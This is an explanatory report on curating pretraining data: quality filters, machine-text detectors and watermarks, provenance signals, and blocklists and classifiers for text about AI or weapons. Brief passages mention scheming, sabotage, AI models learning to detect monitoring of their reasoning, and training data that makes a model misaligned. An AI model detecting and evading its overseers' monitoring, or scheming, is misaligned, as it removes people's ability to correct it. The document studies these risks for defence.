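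But benchmarks can only show losses in what they measure. Deas and colleagues expect common benchmarks to contain very little African American Language, so a model could get worse at understanding it without scoring lower. A chatbot has to understand questions in dialect even if users prefer answers in mainstream English, as African American users did in a study that Deas and colleagues cite. Lucy and colleagues point out that being left out of a corpus isn't always a harm, since some writers don't want companies to train on their work.

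One remedy is to set quotas. Wettig and colleagues divided pages into 576 combinations of topic and format, set a quota of text for each, and filled it with the highest-scoring pages. A forum thread then competes with other forum threads rather than with textbooks. To choose the quotas, they trained hundreds of tiny models on different mixtures and predicted which mixture would give the best scores on MMLU and HellaSwag.

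| Quality filter | Average without quotas | Average with quotas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.6% | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| DCLM | 55.1% | 56.1% |

Quotas helped in every case. MMLU and HellaSwag are also two of the nine benchmarks, and they account for about half of the improvement with DCLM's filter and over a third with FineWeb-Edu's. Still, a developer can apparently have both a broader mixture and better scores. HellaSwag scores were highest with extra text about home, hobbies, fashion and beauty. In Lucy and colleagues' audit, rule-based filters removed 47% of pages about fashion, a larger share than for any other subject.

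Wettig and colleagues also found that copying FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats, without applying its filter, produced up to 84% of the filter's benefit. Much of the apparent selection for quality may therefore be selection for topic and format. But they set their quotas to improve benchmark scores rather than to represent writers fairly, and a classifier that penalises a dialect will still penalise it within each combination of topic and format.

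Another option is to use several classifiers, as *GneissWeb* does with two trained on different examples of good text. Keeping every page that either classifier accepts should bring in more kinds of writer, while keeping only pages that both accept would exclude writers who score poorly on either one. No published audit shows which writers such combinations recover.

Developers can also rewrite discarded pages. *Data as Foundation* (Nguyen, 2026) describes using a language model to rewrite rejected documents, which effectively doubled the amount of useful pretraining text. In earlier work on image captions, Nguyen found that popular filters discarded non-English data that could improve models overall. Rewriting may preserve the facts in a rambling interview or a page in dialect, but it replaces the speaker's words with a language model's, so the model trained on the result still doesn't learn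 how that person talks.

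## Detecting machine-written text and tracing where documents come from

Quality filters don't check who or what wrote a page, and some seem to favour language models' prose. A developer who wants less machine-written text needs other evidence. Detectors look for signs of machine writing in a page's wording. Provenance signals, such as a page's date or the links to it, are evidence of where the page came from.

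### A trained classifier and a perplexity ratio

Open Pangram, the detector that both Pew Research Center and Visokay and colleagues ran on Common Crawl, works much like a quality classifier with different labels. Pangram Labs, which sells detection software, built it by fine-tuning a small language model from Meta on examples of human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated text. Users choose their own cutoffs for its scores. Pew used a single cutoff of 0.2, while *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from there up to 0.63 as edited and anything higher as generated.

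Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It starts from perplexity, the measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Models tend to write text that other models find easy to predict, so low perplexity suggests a machine. (A quality filter that keeps the most predictable pages therefore favours machine-written ones.)

But perplexity also depends on the subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector scores the answer without the request, so the unlikely combination greatly raises the perplexity. The text's log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average even for human writing.

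Binoculars corrects for this with a second, similar model. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log p₁(xᵢ)

log cross-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v) × log p₂(v)

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

Here xᵢ is the actual token at position i, p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for the token at that position, and v runs over every possible token. The numerator measures how surprising the actual words are. The denominator measures how surprising words sampled from the first model would be to the second model. An odd subject raises both numbers, but a person's word choices usually raise the numerator more. Human text scores about 1 on average. Binoculars flags anything below 0.901, and the capybara text scored 0.73.

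Text that models have memorised also scores low. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and Binoculars flagged three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine-written. They note that this could be undesirable when cleaning a training corpus. Random strings of tokens scored about 1.35, so the detector would classify a page of gibberish as human-written.

### How often detectors are wrong

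Visokay and colleagues tested both detectors on benchmark texts of known origin and on web pages from before 2022, when almost everything online was written by people.

| Text | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-written English | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| English texts that people wrote together with a model | 94.2% | 34.1% |
| Machine-written text in other languages | 36.3% | 15.1% |
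| Human-written pages, English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Human-written pages, English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

The researchers set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but it flagged more than 4% of human-written text on real English web pages. These false alarms cluster on particular domains, which suggests that the sites' page templates trigger them rather than the prose.

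Binoculars may be much worse on web pages than on benchmarks. Visokay and colleagues fitted their statistical model to the crawl data and estimated that Binoculars flags nearly the same share of machine-written pages as human-written ones, with a gap of −6 to 4 percentage points depending on the kind of page.

Pangram 4, one of the best commercial detectors, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught 70.8% of the machine-written text in languages other than English. General-purpose models have caught up with Pangram on clean English text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading chatbots who had written a document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. The researchers had removed non-English text,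 machine-translated spam and other messy web data from the human set, so a corpus builder should expect more false alarms.

Price is the main obstacle to using these detectors on a corpus. At standard prices, Desai and colleagues paid $27 per 1,000 documents for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 for Pangram 4.1. At those rates, scanning the 9.7 billion web documents behind Olmo 3 would cost about $260 million with GPT-6.1 Sol or $3.6 billion with Pangram 4.1. Open Pangram is free to download, and Visokay and colleagues ran it at about 30 texts a second. One copy would take about ten years to scan the Olmo 3 documents, but a thousand copies would finish in under four days. So most corpus builders who scan everything will probably use a weaker detector.

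**Length.** A Binoculars-style score is roughly an average over tokens, and averages over fewer tokens vary more. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to a fixed threshold. If it flags a share α of human texts with n₀ tokens, then at n tokens it flags

1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x, and z is the point with a share α above it. For α = 1%, z is 2.33. At a quarter of the length, the threshold is only 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12% of human texts exceed it. In their experiments, a Binoculars threshold meant to flag 5% of human passages with 200 tokens flagged 16.7% of those with 50 tokens and 29.4% of those with 10.

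The formula assumes that the average score stays the same at every length. With a simpler detector based on raw probability, short human passages looked less machine-like on average, so false alarms fell to 1% at 10 tokens, but it also caught hardly any machine-written text at that length. On English pages from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.9% of the longest and 2.2% of the medium ones, while Binoculars did worst on the shortest.

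**Domain.** False-alarm rates on the same pages varied by type of site. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.2% of .com pages and 2.2% of .edu pages, while Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0% and 4.9%. Encyclopedic writing seems especially prone to false alarms. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) reports that a trained detector flagged 339 of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia texts, or 17%. At a length of 50 tokens, Janga and Zhan's probability-based detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of news passages with the same threshold. Removing Wikipedia-style prose would be a serious mistake, since many developers treat it as a model of good text.

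Five popular English-trained detectors worked poorly on Kazakh text in Ozaman's *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026). One wrongly flagged 81.4% of passages written before ChatGPT. With thresholds reset to allow about 1% false alarms, none caught more than 1.3% of machine-written passages. Ozaman's own Kazakh detector wrongly flagged 0.9% of human passages. It caught 85.2% of machine-written passages from models whose output it had trained on, but only 61.3% from two Kazakh models whose output it hadn't.

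*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detectors across eight languages and six kinds of text, including pages written for search engines. With false alarms held to about 1%, the best of the trained classifiers had an average F1 score of 91%, and Binoculars had 54%. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on other texts from the same benchmark.

*IdeaLens* (2026) reports that the open Pangram model caught 81.8% of machine-written documents on average across 19 evaluations, but none of 200 that had been through a "humanizer", software that rewords text to avoid detection. Pangram 4 caught 78.5% of those 200. A content farm that expects search engines to penalise machine-written text has a reason to use such software.

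Light editing is hard for a different reason. People disagree about what should count as AI-written. In one benchmark that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edit changed a median of 2% of the words, and the text still counted as AI prose. Pangram would label it human. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, classified 118 of 1,000 articles differently. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both detectors rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI", but produced many more false positives when "mixed" labels also counted.

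None of these tests used video transcripts. Automatic captions lack punctuation and contain recognition errors, which may make detectors less accurate. When Wu and colleagues inserted, deleted or swapped characters, Binoculars' best F1 score fell from 76% to 46%.

### Writers using a second language

In a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, cited by Hans and colleagues, commercial detectors marked 48% to 76% of essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, as machine-written. The usual explanation is that learners choose common words and simple sentences, which models predict easily. Trained classifiers may have the same problem, because *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) finds that they mostly respond to how typical a text is, which is roughly what perplexity measures.

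Later results vary a lot by detector. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test of sixteen systems that again flagged learners' essays more often. But Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners, with or without grammar corrections. According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Pangram's May 2026 version falsely flags non-native English less often than earlier versions did.

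The largest study, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers, each in its original form and after a native speaker edited it. The table shows some results for documents from 2018 to 2022.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
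| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Better English halved false alarms for one detector and raised them for another. The study has no papers by native speakers, so it can't show whether the detectors' false alarm rates differ between native and non-native speakers. A detector that flags every document has a threshold that doesn't suit academic prose.

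The bias may also depend on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were harder to predict than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* suggests that some of the apparent bias comes from the conditions in which a group usually writes, such as exams, where essays follow a strict format regardless of who writes them.

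A poorly chosen detector would remove from a corpus much of the English written outside English-speaking countries. Language filters already discard some of this text.

### How many flags are right

Suppose 10% of a million pages are machine-written. A detector that catches 95% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human text would correctly flag 95,000 of the 100,000 machine-written pages and wrongly flag 9,000 of the 900,000 human-written ones. About 91% of its flags (95,000 of 104,000) would be correct.

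If only 1% of the pages are machine-written, the same detector correctly flags 9,500 pages and wrongly flags 9,900, so 49% of its flags are correct.

The table also includes Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% for the web in August 2026, and a second detector with Open Pangram's error rates for English.

| Share of pages that are machine-written | Flags that are right: 95% caught, 1% false alarms | Flags that are right: 72% caught, 4.5% false alarms |
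| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 97% | 83% |
| 10% | 91% | 64% |
| 1% | 49% | 14% |

Pew Research Center's data on American university sites illustrate the problem. Before ChatGPT, Open Pangram flagged about 0.5% of .edu pages, presumably nearly all by mistake. In 2026 it flagged 1.03% of 1,571 pages, or 16 pages. If the false-alarm rate hasn't changed, people wrote about eight of those. On .com pages, the rate rose from about 1.1% to 9.35%, so only about one in nine flags is likely to be false.

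Visokay and colleagues estimate that a much higher share of .edu pages, 6.1%, is machine-written. The differences in page length and threshold that help explain the gap between the two groups' overall estimates probably help explain this gap too.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but it may not improve precision. Open Pangram and Binoculars jointly flagged 0.3% of 1.77 million English and bilingual pages from before 2022, and 58% of machine-written benchmark texts. If 1% of pages were machine-written, those rates would make about two thirds of the joint flags correct. However, if Binoculars really flags web pages almost at random, requiring its agreement would discard most of Open Pangram's flags, whether correct or not, and precision wouldn't improve.

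Mistaking human writing for machine-written text usually does much less harm to a corpus builder than to a student accused of cheating. Losing a random 1% of human pages would hardly matter, but losses concentrated in certain kinds of writing, such as encyclopedia articles or bilingual pages, could harm the corpus.

### Dates

Provenance signals avoid some of these errors because they don't depend on style. Most of them need somebody's cooperation.

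| Signal | What it shows | Who has to cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication date | When the publisher says the page appeared | The publisher |
| Capture before November 2022 | That the saved text is older than ChatGPT | Only the crawler |
| Domain ending | Sometimes, what kind of organisation runs the site | The registry that controls the ending |
| Link rank | How well connected the domain is | Owners of other sites |
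| Platform label | That someone declared or detected AI use | The uploader or the platform |
| Signed metadata (C2PA) | Who signed a file and what history they recorded | The toolmaker, and everyone who handles the file |
| Text watermark (SynthID-Text) | That a particular model probably chose the words | The model's developer |

Most pages in Pew's samples had no publication date. A publisher can enter any date, or keep the old one after having a model rewrite the page. Dates mentioned in the text are also unreliable evidence. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes treated a mention of a date before 2022 as proof that a human wrote the text. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy was 80.3% overall but 35.4% when it used this reasoning.

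The date a crawler saved the page is much better evidence, because the publisher can't change it later. A developer can keep only snapshots taken before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 older pages, which suggests that such snapshots contain very little text from modern language models.

Text from before ChatGPT can contain older kinds of machine output. Ozaman checked 52 of the Kazakh passages from that period and judged only 33 to be valid samples of human writing. Of the rest, 12 were broken or cut short, five read like machine translation, and two were boilerplate or partly Russian. Desai and colleagues also found web snippets that had AI-written summaries attached, though they were labelled as older than 2022. Anyone who relies on a date cutoff should therefore check that nobody has added to the text since.

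The larger drawback is that the corpus stops in 2022, so a model trained on it would have no information about later science, law or software. A developer could apply the cutoff only to general web pages and take newer material from trusted sources, but would then have to decide which sources to trust.

### Domain endings and links

Some domain endings are restricted to certain kinds of organizations. In the United States, .gov is for government bodies and .edu is for accredited colleges and universities. Anyone can register a domain with an ending like .org, so that ending is weak evidence of who owns the site. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 5.8% of .gov pages and 6.1% of .edu pages contained machine-written text in August 2026, compared with 14.6% for .org and 29.5% for .com.

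The restricted endings are also rare. Pew's 2026 samples had 18 .com pages for every .edu or .gov page. Keeping only pages with restricted endings would remove nearly all journalism, fiction, forums and personal writing.

Every domain has a link rank, and the most-linked of the six tiers has the least machine-written text. Suppose a developer starts with a million pages from August 2026 that have enough text to test, and drops the two least-linked tiers. By Visokay and colleagues' estimates, those tiers hold 705,000 of the pages. Roughly 26% of these are machine-written, so the filter removes about 185,000 machine-written pages and 520,000 human-written ones.

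Nearly a fifth of the 295,000 remaining pages would still be machine-written. The filter removes about 77% of machine-written pages (its recall), but only 26% of the pages it removes are machine-written (its precision). Deleting pages at random would have a precision of 24%.

Keeping only the top tier would leave 27,000 of the million pages, and 11.6% of those would still contain machine-written text. It would also discard most pages from small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Link rank can also be misleading, because some site owners buy links and others take over old addresses that already have them. In the DCLM experiments, keeping only the best-linked fifth of pages produced a worse model than using no filter.

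### Labels, signed metadata and watermarks

A platform label such as YouTube's "altered content" is useful when present, but its absence shows very little. *AI use in American newspapers* reports that newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI, and content farms have even less reason to do so. A platform can run a detector and apply labels based on the results, but the labels will then include the detector's mistakes. Labels can also disappear when a corpus builder extracts the text.

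Signed metadata is harder to forge than unsigned metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google, publishes a standard for signing it.

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record of how it made or changed a file.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the content and signs the record and fingerprint with a secret key.
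3. Anyone can check the signature with a public certificate. If someone has altered the content without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

The signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. Anyone can also remove the record, which leaves an ordinary unsigned file. The standard is most useful for pictures, audio and video. It adds little to a text corpus unless the builder checks the record and saves the result before extracting the text, because the signed file isn't kept in the corpus.

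A text watermark is in the choice of words, so it survives copying and extraction. Google DeepMind developed one such watermark, SynthID-Text, for its Gemini models. At each step, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random-looking score for every candidate next token. The model draws several candidates in proportion to their usual probabilities, and knockout rounds favour those with higher scores. Someone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether their average is higher than expected by chance.

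The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler design, the green-list watermark. Suppose the key marks half of all tokens as green at each position, and the model leans towards green ones. Text without the watermark should be about half green. For a text of n tokens with G green ones, the test statistic is

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

If 120 of 200 tokens are green, z is 2.8, a score that about 0.2% of unmarked texts would reach by chance. If 30 of 50 are green, the share is still 60%, but z is only 1.4, which about 8% of unmarked texts would reach. Janga and Zhan note that watermark tests, like other detectors, are therefore weaker on short text.

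One advantage of a watermark over ordinary detectors is that its false-alarm rate follows from the mathematics and shouldn't depend much on how well the writer knows English. But Hans and colleagues point out that watermarking requires full control over the model that generates the text. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the watermark out, and rewording or translating a marked text with another model can erase it. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Corpus builders also need the key or access to a checking service for each developer's watermark.

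### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. It doesn't prescribe C2PA, SynthID-Text or any other method. The marking has to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible. Marking isn't required when a system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in.

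Whoever uses such a system to publish text that informs the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that the text is artificial, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Egg recipes would probably not count as a matter of public interest.

The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add machine-readable marks.

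The law will help corpus builders slowly, since it does not cover machine-written pages published before it applied. It requires the company that provides the generator to mark the text, but the website that publishes the text may reword it. Marks are also useful only if corpus builders can read them, and developers may choose different marking methods.

### Accuracy and speculation

A developer who knows that a language model wrote a page still doesn't know whether the page is accurate. Dolezal and colleagues found no link between the amount of AI text in a month's new websites and the share of false claims, although their test was small. Desai and colleagues separate who wrote a text's prose from who had its ideas. If a researcher has a model translate a careful paper on AI safety, the ideas are human but the prose is machine-written. A detector might flag the translation, and *Claiming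 to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram 4.1's documentation puts AI translations outside the detector's intended scope.

A developer could keep such pages and label their source for the model, but even a correct label would not show whether evidence supports the pages' claims.

Filters based on these signals can keep low-quality speculation about AI and remove better material. A good detector would keep the invented blog post about a robot revolt because a person wrote it. A date cutoff and a link-rank filter would keep it too if it dated from 2019 and was on a well-linked site. A November 2022 cutoff would also keep decades of fiction about murderous computers, while removing almost everything researchers have since measured about how chatbots behave.

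## Removing, rewriting or labelling text about AI

None of the filters described so far checks whether a page is about AI. A developer who wants to treat such pages differently has to find them by subject, and can then delete them, give them less weight, rewrite them or label them.

### A blocklist for AI text

Tice and colleagues needed a corpus with very little text about AI for their experiment on self-fulfilling misalignment. They wrote a blocklist of 685 terms in nine categories by hand, choosing terms that tend to occur in writing about misbehaving AIs, such as "superintelligence" and "The Terminator".

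| Category | Terms | Examples | Effect of a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science-fiction agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | Removes the document |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Removes the document |
| AI labs | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Removes the document |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF (a post-training method), transformer | Removes the document |
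| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | Removes it only alongside a negative term |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | Removes it only alongside an entity term |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | Removes it only alongside an entity term |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Removes it only alongside an entity term |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | Removes it only alongside an entity term |

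The rule amounts to three steps:

1. If the document contains any of the 221 terms in the first four rows, remove it.
2. Otherwise, look for the 128 entity terms. If there are none, keep the document.
3. If there is one, look for the 336 terms in the last four rows. If any of them occurs, remove the document. If none does, keep it.

The search ignores case. It also covers the full text, so a document can match even if its entity term and negative term are unrelated and thousands of words apart. Long documents are therefore much more likely to match. Suppose each 500-word stretch of ordinary talk has a 5% chance of containing an entity term and a 30% chance of containing a negative one. A 500-word article would match 1.5% of the time. A three-hour video transcript has 54 such stretches, so it would almost certainly contain a negative term and would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁴) of containing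 an entity term. At those rates, the rule would remove nearly every long transcript, whatever its subject.

Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents to check the list. Some had nothing to do with AI, some discussed it neutrally, and a few showed AIs behaving well. The other 230 showed AIs or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The finished list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. They replaced the flagged text with random repeats from the rest of the corpus.

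Recall on other documents could be lower, because the researchers designed the list around these 230. Most of the labelled documents also came from web pages with science-fiction terms, the forum LessWrong, and a collection of AI safety literature, where the vocabulary is easy to spot. A story that describes a hostile machine without using any of the usual words would probably not have been in the sample.

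### What the rule removes

The table below applies the rule to invented sentences, each standing for a whole document. It uses only the example terms that Tice and colleagues give.

| Text | Matching terms | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "This robot vacuum kills 99% of household bacteria." | robot, kills | Removed |
| "The robot team won the football final by three goals." | robot, goals | Removed |
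| "The storm wrecked a transformer, and 400 homes lost power." | transformer | Removed |
| "OpenAI has leased a second office in Dublin." | OpenAI | Removed |
| "AI will cure every disease by 2030, and nobody will need a job." | AI | Kept |
| "Your laptop is plotting against you." | None | Kept |

Only the two sentences that speculate about machines survive. They are deliberately awkward cases, and the full list might catch one or both. But the sentence about a cure for every disease shows a gap in the rule, which targets negative portrayals and so can let unsupported optimism pass.

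The most frequent matches in the real corpus suggest that accidental matches like the robot vacuum are common. "MI" with "risk" was among the top 20. Tice and colleagues class "MI" as AI safety vocabulary, so it presumably stands for machine intelligence, but doctors also use it for myocardial infarction (a heart attack), so a page about reducing the risk of an MI would match. "Agents" with "risk" was also in the top 20, and would match an estate agent's page about flood risk. The researchers report that the removed documents mostly cover science, software, biology and ecology, and military or government topics.

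They also print a few of the removed documents. One is part of a podcast transcript in which the host, Jordan Harbinger, mostly advertises a free networking course. The guest, Byron Reese, then says that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any other species of equal intelligence. The document ends with a quiz question about the name of the course. None of the printed example terms occurs in this passage, so the match must come from an unlisted term or from another part of the document. The passage is a good example of low-quality speculation in a transcript, although it is literally about a rival species and doesn't mention AI. Another removed document is a plain news report of a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University about military uses of AI. A developer would probably want to keep that report.

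Tice and colleagues say the rule is probably unsuitable for production training runs because they favoured recall over precision. This was reasonable for their experiment, since a leftover story about a scheming AI could blur the result, while losing a page about electricity hardly mattered. But a commercial assistant has to know what a language model is and who makes it, and the rule removes every document that mentions an LLM or OpenAI. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on standard benchmarks and the unfiltered model 49%, but those benchmarks contain few questions about AI.

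For the same reasons, 9.30% is not an estimate of how much bad AI content a corpus contains. It includes text about heart attacks and robot football, as well as good research, and it leaves out nonsense about AI that avoids the listed words. "Machine learning" and "neural networks", both ordinary terms in technical writing, were among the most frequent matches. The figure also comes from DCLM's corpus, whose pages predate 2023 and had already passed a quality classifier. A crawl from 2026 would presumably contain far more text about AI.

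### A word list followed by a classifier

A developer can make a subject filter much more precise by using the word list only to pick candidates, then running a trained classifier on them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter in *Deep Ignorance* to stop models from learning facts related to biological weapons.

The researchers started from 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of a biosecurity test had already collected as examples of the unwanted knowledge, along with 66,360 papers on general biology. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the unwanted papers and then checked whether each term was relevant by itself. The researchers kept the 6,178 terms that were reasonably specific to the unwanted papers. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus without further checks. This step clears 91.58% of pretraining documents and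 takes almost no computation.

The classifier is ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all their expert labels were for scientific papers, and they worried the classifier would miss the same facts in another form. So they had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and added the rewritten versions to the training set. They also added web pages that the word list had flagged and a larger model had labelled. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

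On a test set of papers and their rewritten versions, the word list alone had 98% recall and 58% precision. Precision fell to 44% when O'Brien and colleagues added the web pages. It must be lower on a real corpus, where targets are rarer, because about a third of the test documents were targets. The word list alone would have removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, while the list and classifier together removed 0.94% at a classifier threshold of 0.5. If that threshold is about right, only one in nine documents the list flagged was a target. In their main experiments, the researchers used a threshold of 0.0105 because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

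Adding the classifier only slightly weakened the filter's effect. Models' average score on the biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, was 39.7% without filtering, 29.9% with the word list alone and 30.5% with both stages. The average on four general tests was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the list alone and 57.4% with both stages.

Anthropic built a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the same year. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of classifier, from simple name matching to a large language model with written instructions. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used a model to write harmful and harmless examples. The large model with instructions scored best on these examples, with an F1 of 0.96, and a small fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

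The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried having it recheck the documents that the small classifier flagged. This filtering was meant to lower accuracy on weapons questions, but the resulting language model did slightly better on them than one trained without any filter. They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the artificial examples, and that brief instructions may not capture a subtle definition of harm. They used the small classifier alone instead, which at their chosen threshold cut accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy (2.9 of 8.7 points), with no significant loss on other tests.

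### Aiming a filter at unsupported speculation

Most of these methods would work for any subject. A developer could use the entity terms from Tice and colleagues' list to find candidate documents, then train a classifier to pick out the unsupported speculation. Suppose the list flags 93,000 of a million documents, and 10,000 of those are unsupported speculation. A classifier that catches 90% of the speculation and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would remove 9,000 + 4,150 = 13,150 documents. About 68% of the removed documents would be speculation, compared with 11% if the developer removed everything the list flagged.

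The labelled examples are much harder to replace. O'Brien and colleagues could borrow papers that experts had already sorted, and a fact about a virus is on the list of unwanted subjects or it isn't. No comparable collection exists for speculation about AI. As with slop, labellers would probably agree more if they answered several narrow questions about each passage:

- Does it make a claim about what AI systems do or will do?
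- Does it offer any evidence, source or worked-out argument for the claim?
- Is it fiction?
- Is the writer making the claim, or reporting and criticising someone else's?

A developer could then choose which combinations to remove. For example, it could keep fiction and serious forecasts and drop only claims the writer gives no support for.

AI researchers are the obvious labellers, but they disagree strongly about AI risk, and some may judge evidence weak because they dislike the conclusion. Paying people with opposing views to label the same passages would at least show where they disagree. A language model could label far more text, but its judgements about AI may depend on the material the developer wants to filter. An AI company that decides which claims about AI are unsupported also has a conflict of interest, because it would be judging criticism of its own products, so outsiders should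 be able to read the labelling instructions and a sample of the decisions.

The classifier would also often lack the evidence behind a claim. ModernBERT can process only a limited amount of text at once, so O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into pieces and removed a document if any piece scored above the threshold. That makes sense for a recipe for a pathogen, but a forecast may give its conclusion in one piece and its reasons in another, and text extraction may have deleted the links to its sources. The classifier might instead learn to recognise cautious wording, which a content farm can easily copy.

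Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe effective strategies for misbehaviour, such as scheming or sabotage. Tice and colleagues also mention detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being monitored. A filter for such material would remove careful research and leave low-quality speculation in place. It might work well, since filtering seems most effective against specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much less well against general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model can pick those up without precise facts. They also found that filtered models could still use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them, so a model with a search tool could look the papers up.

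Even a good classifier can miss harmful data. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Lower weights and quality tags

Deletion treats a page that the classifier finds slightly suspicious in the same way as one that it is sure about. A developer can instead reduce how much each text counts. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared several such methods on toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns to raise the log-probability of every sentence in the corpus. Deletion multiplies the contribution of a bad document by 0. One of the weighting methods multiplies the contribution of each sentence by

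weight = exp(R / β)

where R is the sentence's score and β controls how much the score matters. For toxic language, R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic. If β is 0.5, a sentence that is 90% likely to be toxic has a weight of exp(−1.8), or 0.17, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of 0.98.

Quality tagging keeps every sentence in the training data at full weight and labels it. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. The model learns both kinds of text and which marker precedes each. When someone uses the model, the software puts the "good" marker first, and the model continues with the kind of text that usually followed that marker in training.

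Tags gave the best trade-off. The average toxicity score of generated text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with tags. Filtering was the only method that reduced unwanted text more than tags did, and only on one of the three tasks, Python formatting. Tagging sentences also worked much better than tagging whole documents. The test is old and small, with models of only 124 million parameters, but the finding about sentences applies well to podcasts. In the Harbinger transcript, a developer could tag the remark about genocidal conflict and leave the rest untagged.

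Chen and colleagues object that a model trained with tags still learns the harmful material, and a clever prompt may bring it out. This is a serious problem for text about weapons but a much smaller one for speculation about AI. An assistant should be able to explain what people predict about AI, including the silly predictions, as long as it doesn't treat them as facts about itself.

Developers can give a text less weight in training when its label is uncertain, instead of either keeping or removing it. For example, if a classifier gives a forecast a 60% chance of being unsupported, a developer can count it at less than half the normal weight. Developers who already set quotas for different kinds of text, as the Olmo 3 team did, could similarly draw fewer pages from a bin of doubtful text about AI.

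### Rewriting text in context

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, both rewrote and tagged harmful web pages. They scored each page from 0 (safe) to 5 with two classifiers and took the higher score. A language model then rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as podcasts, classroom lectures and other formats that explain why the content is sensitive. It turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned those conversations into articles on ethics.

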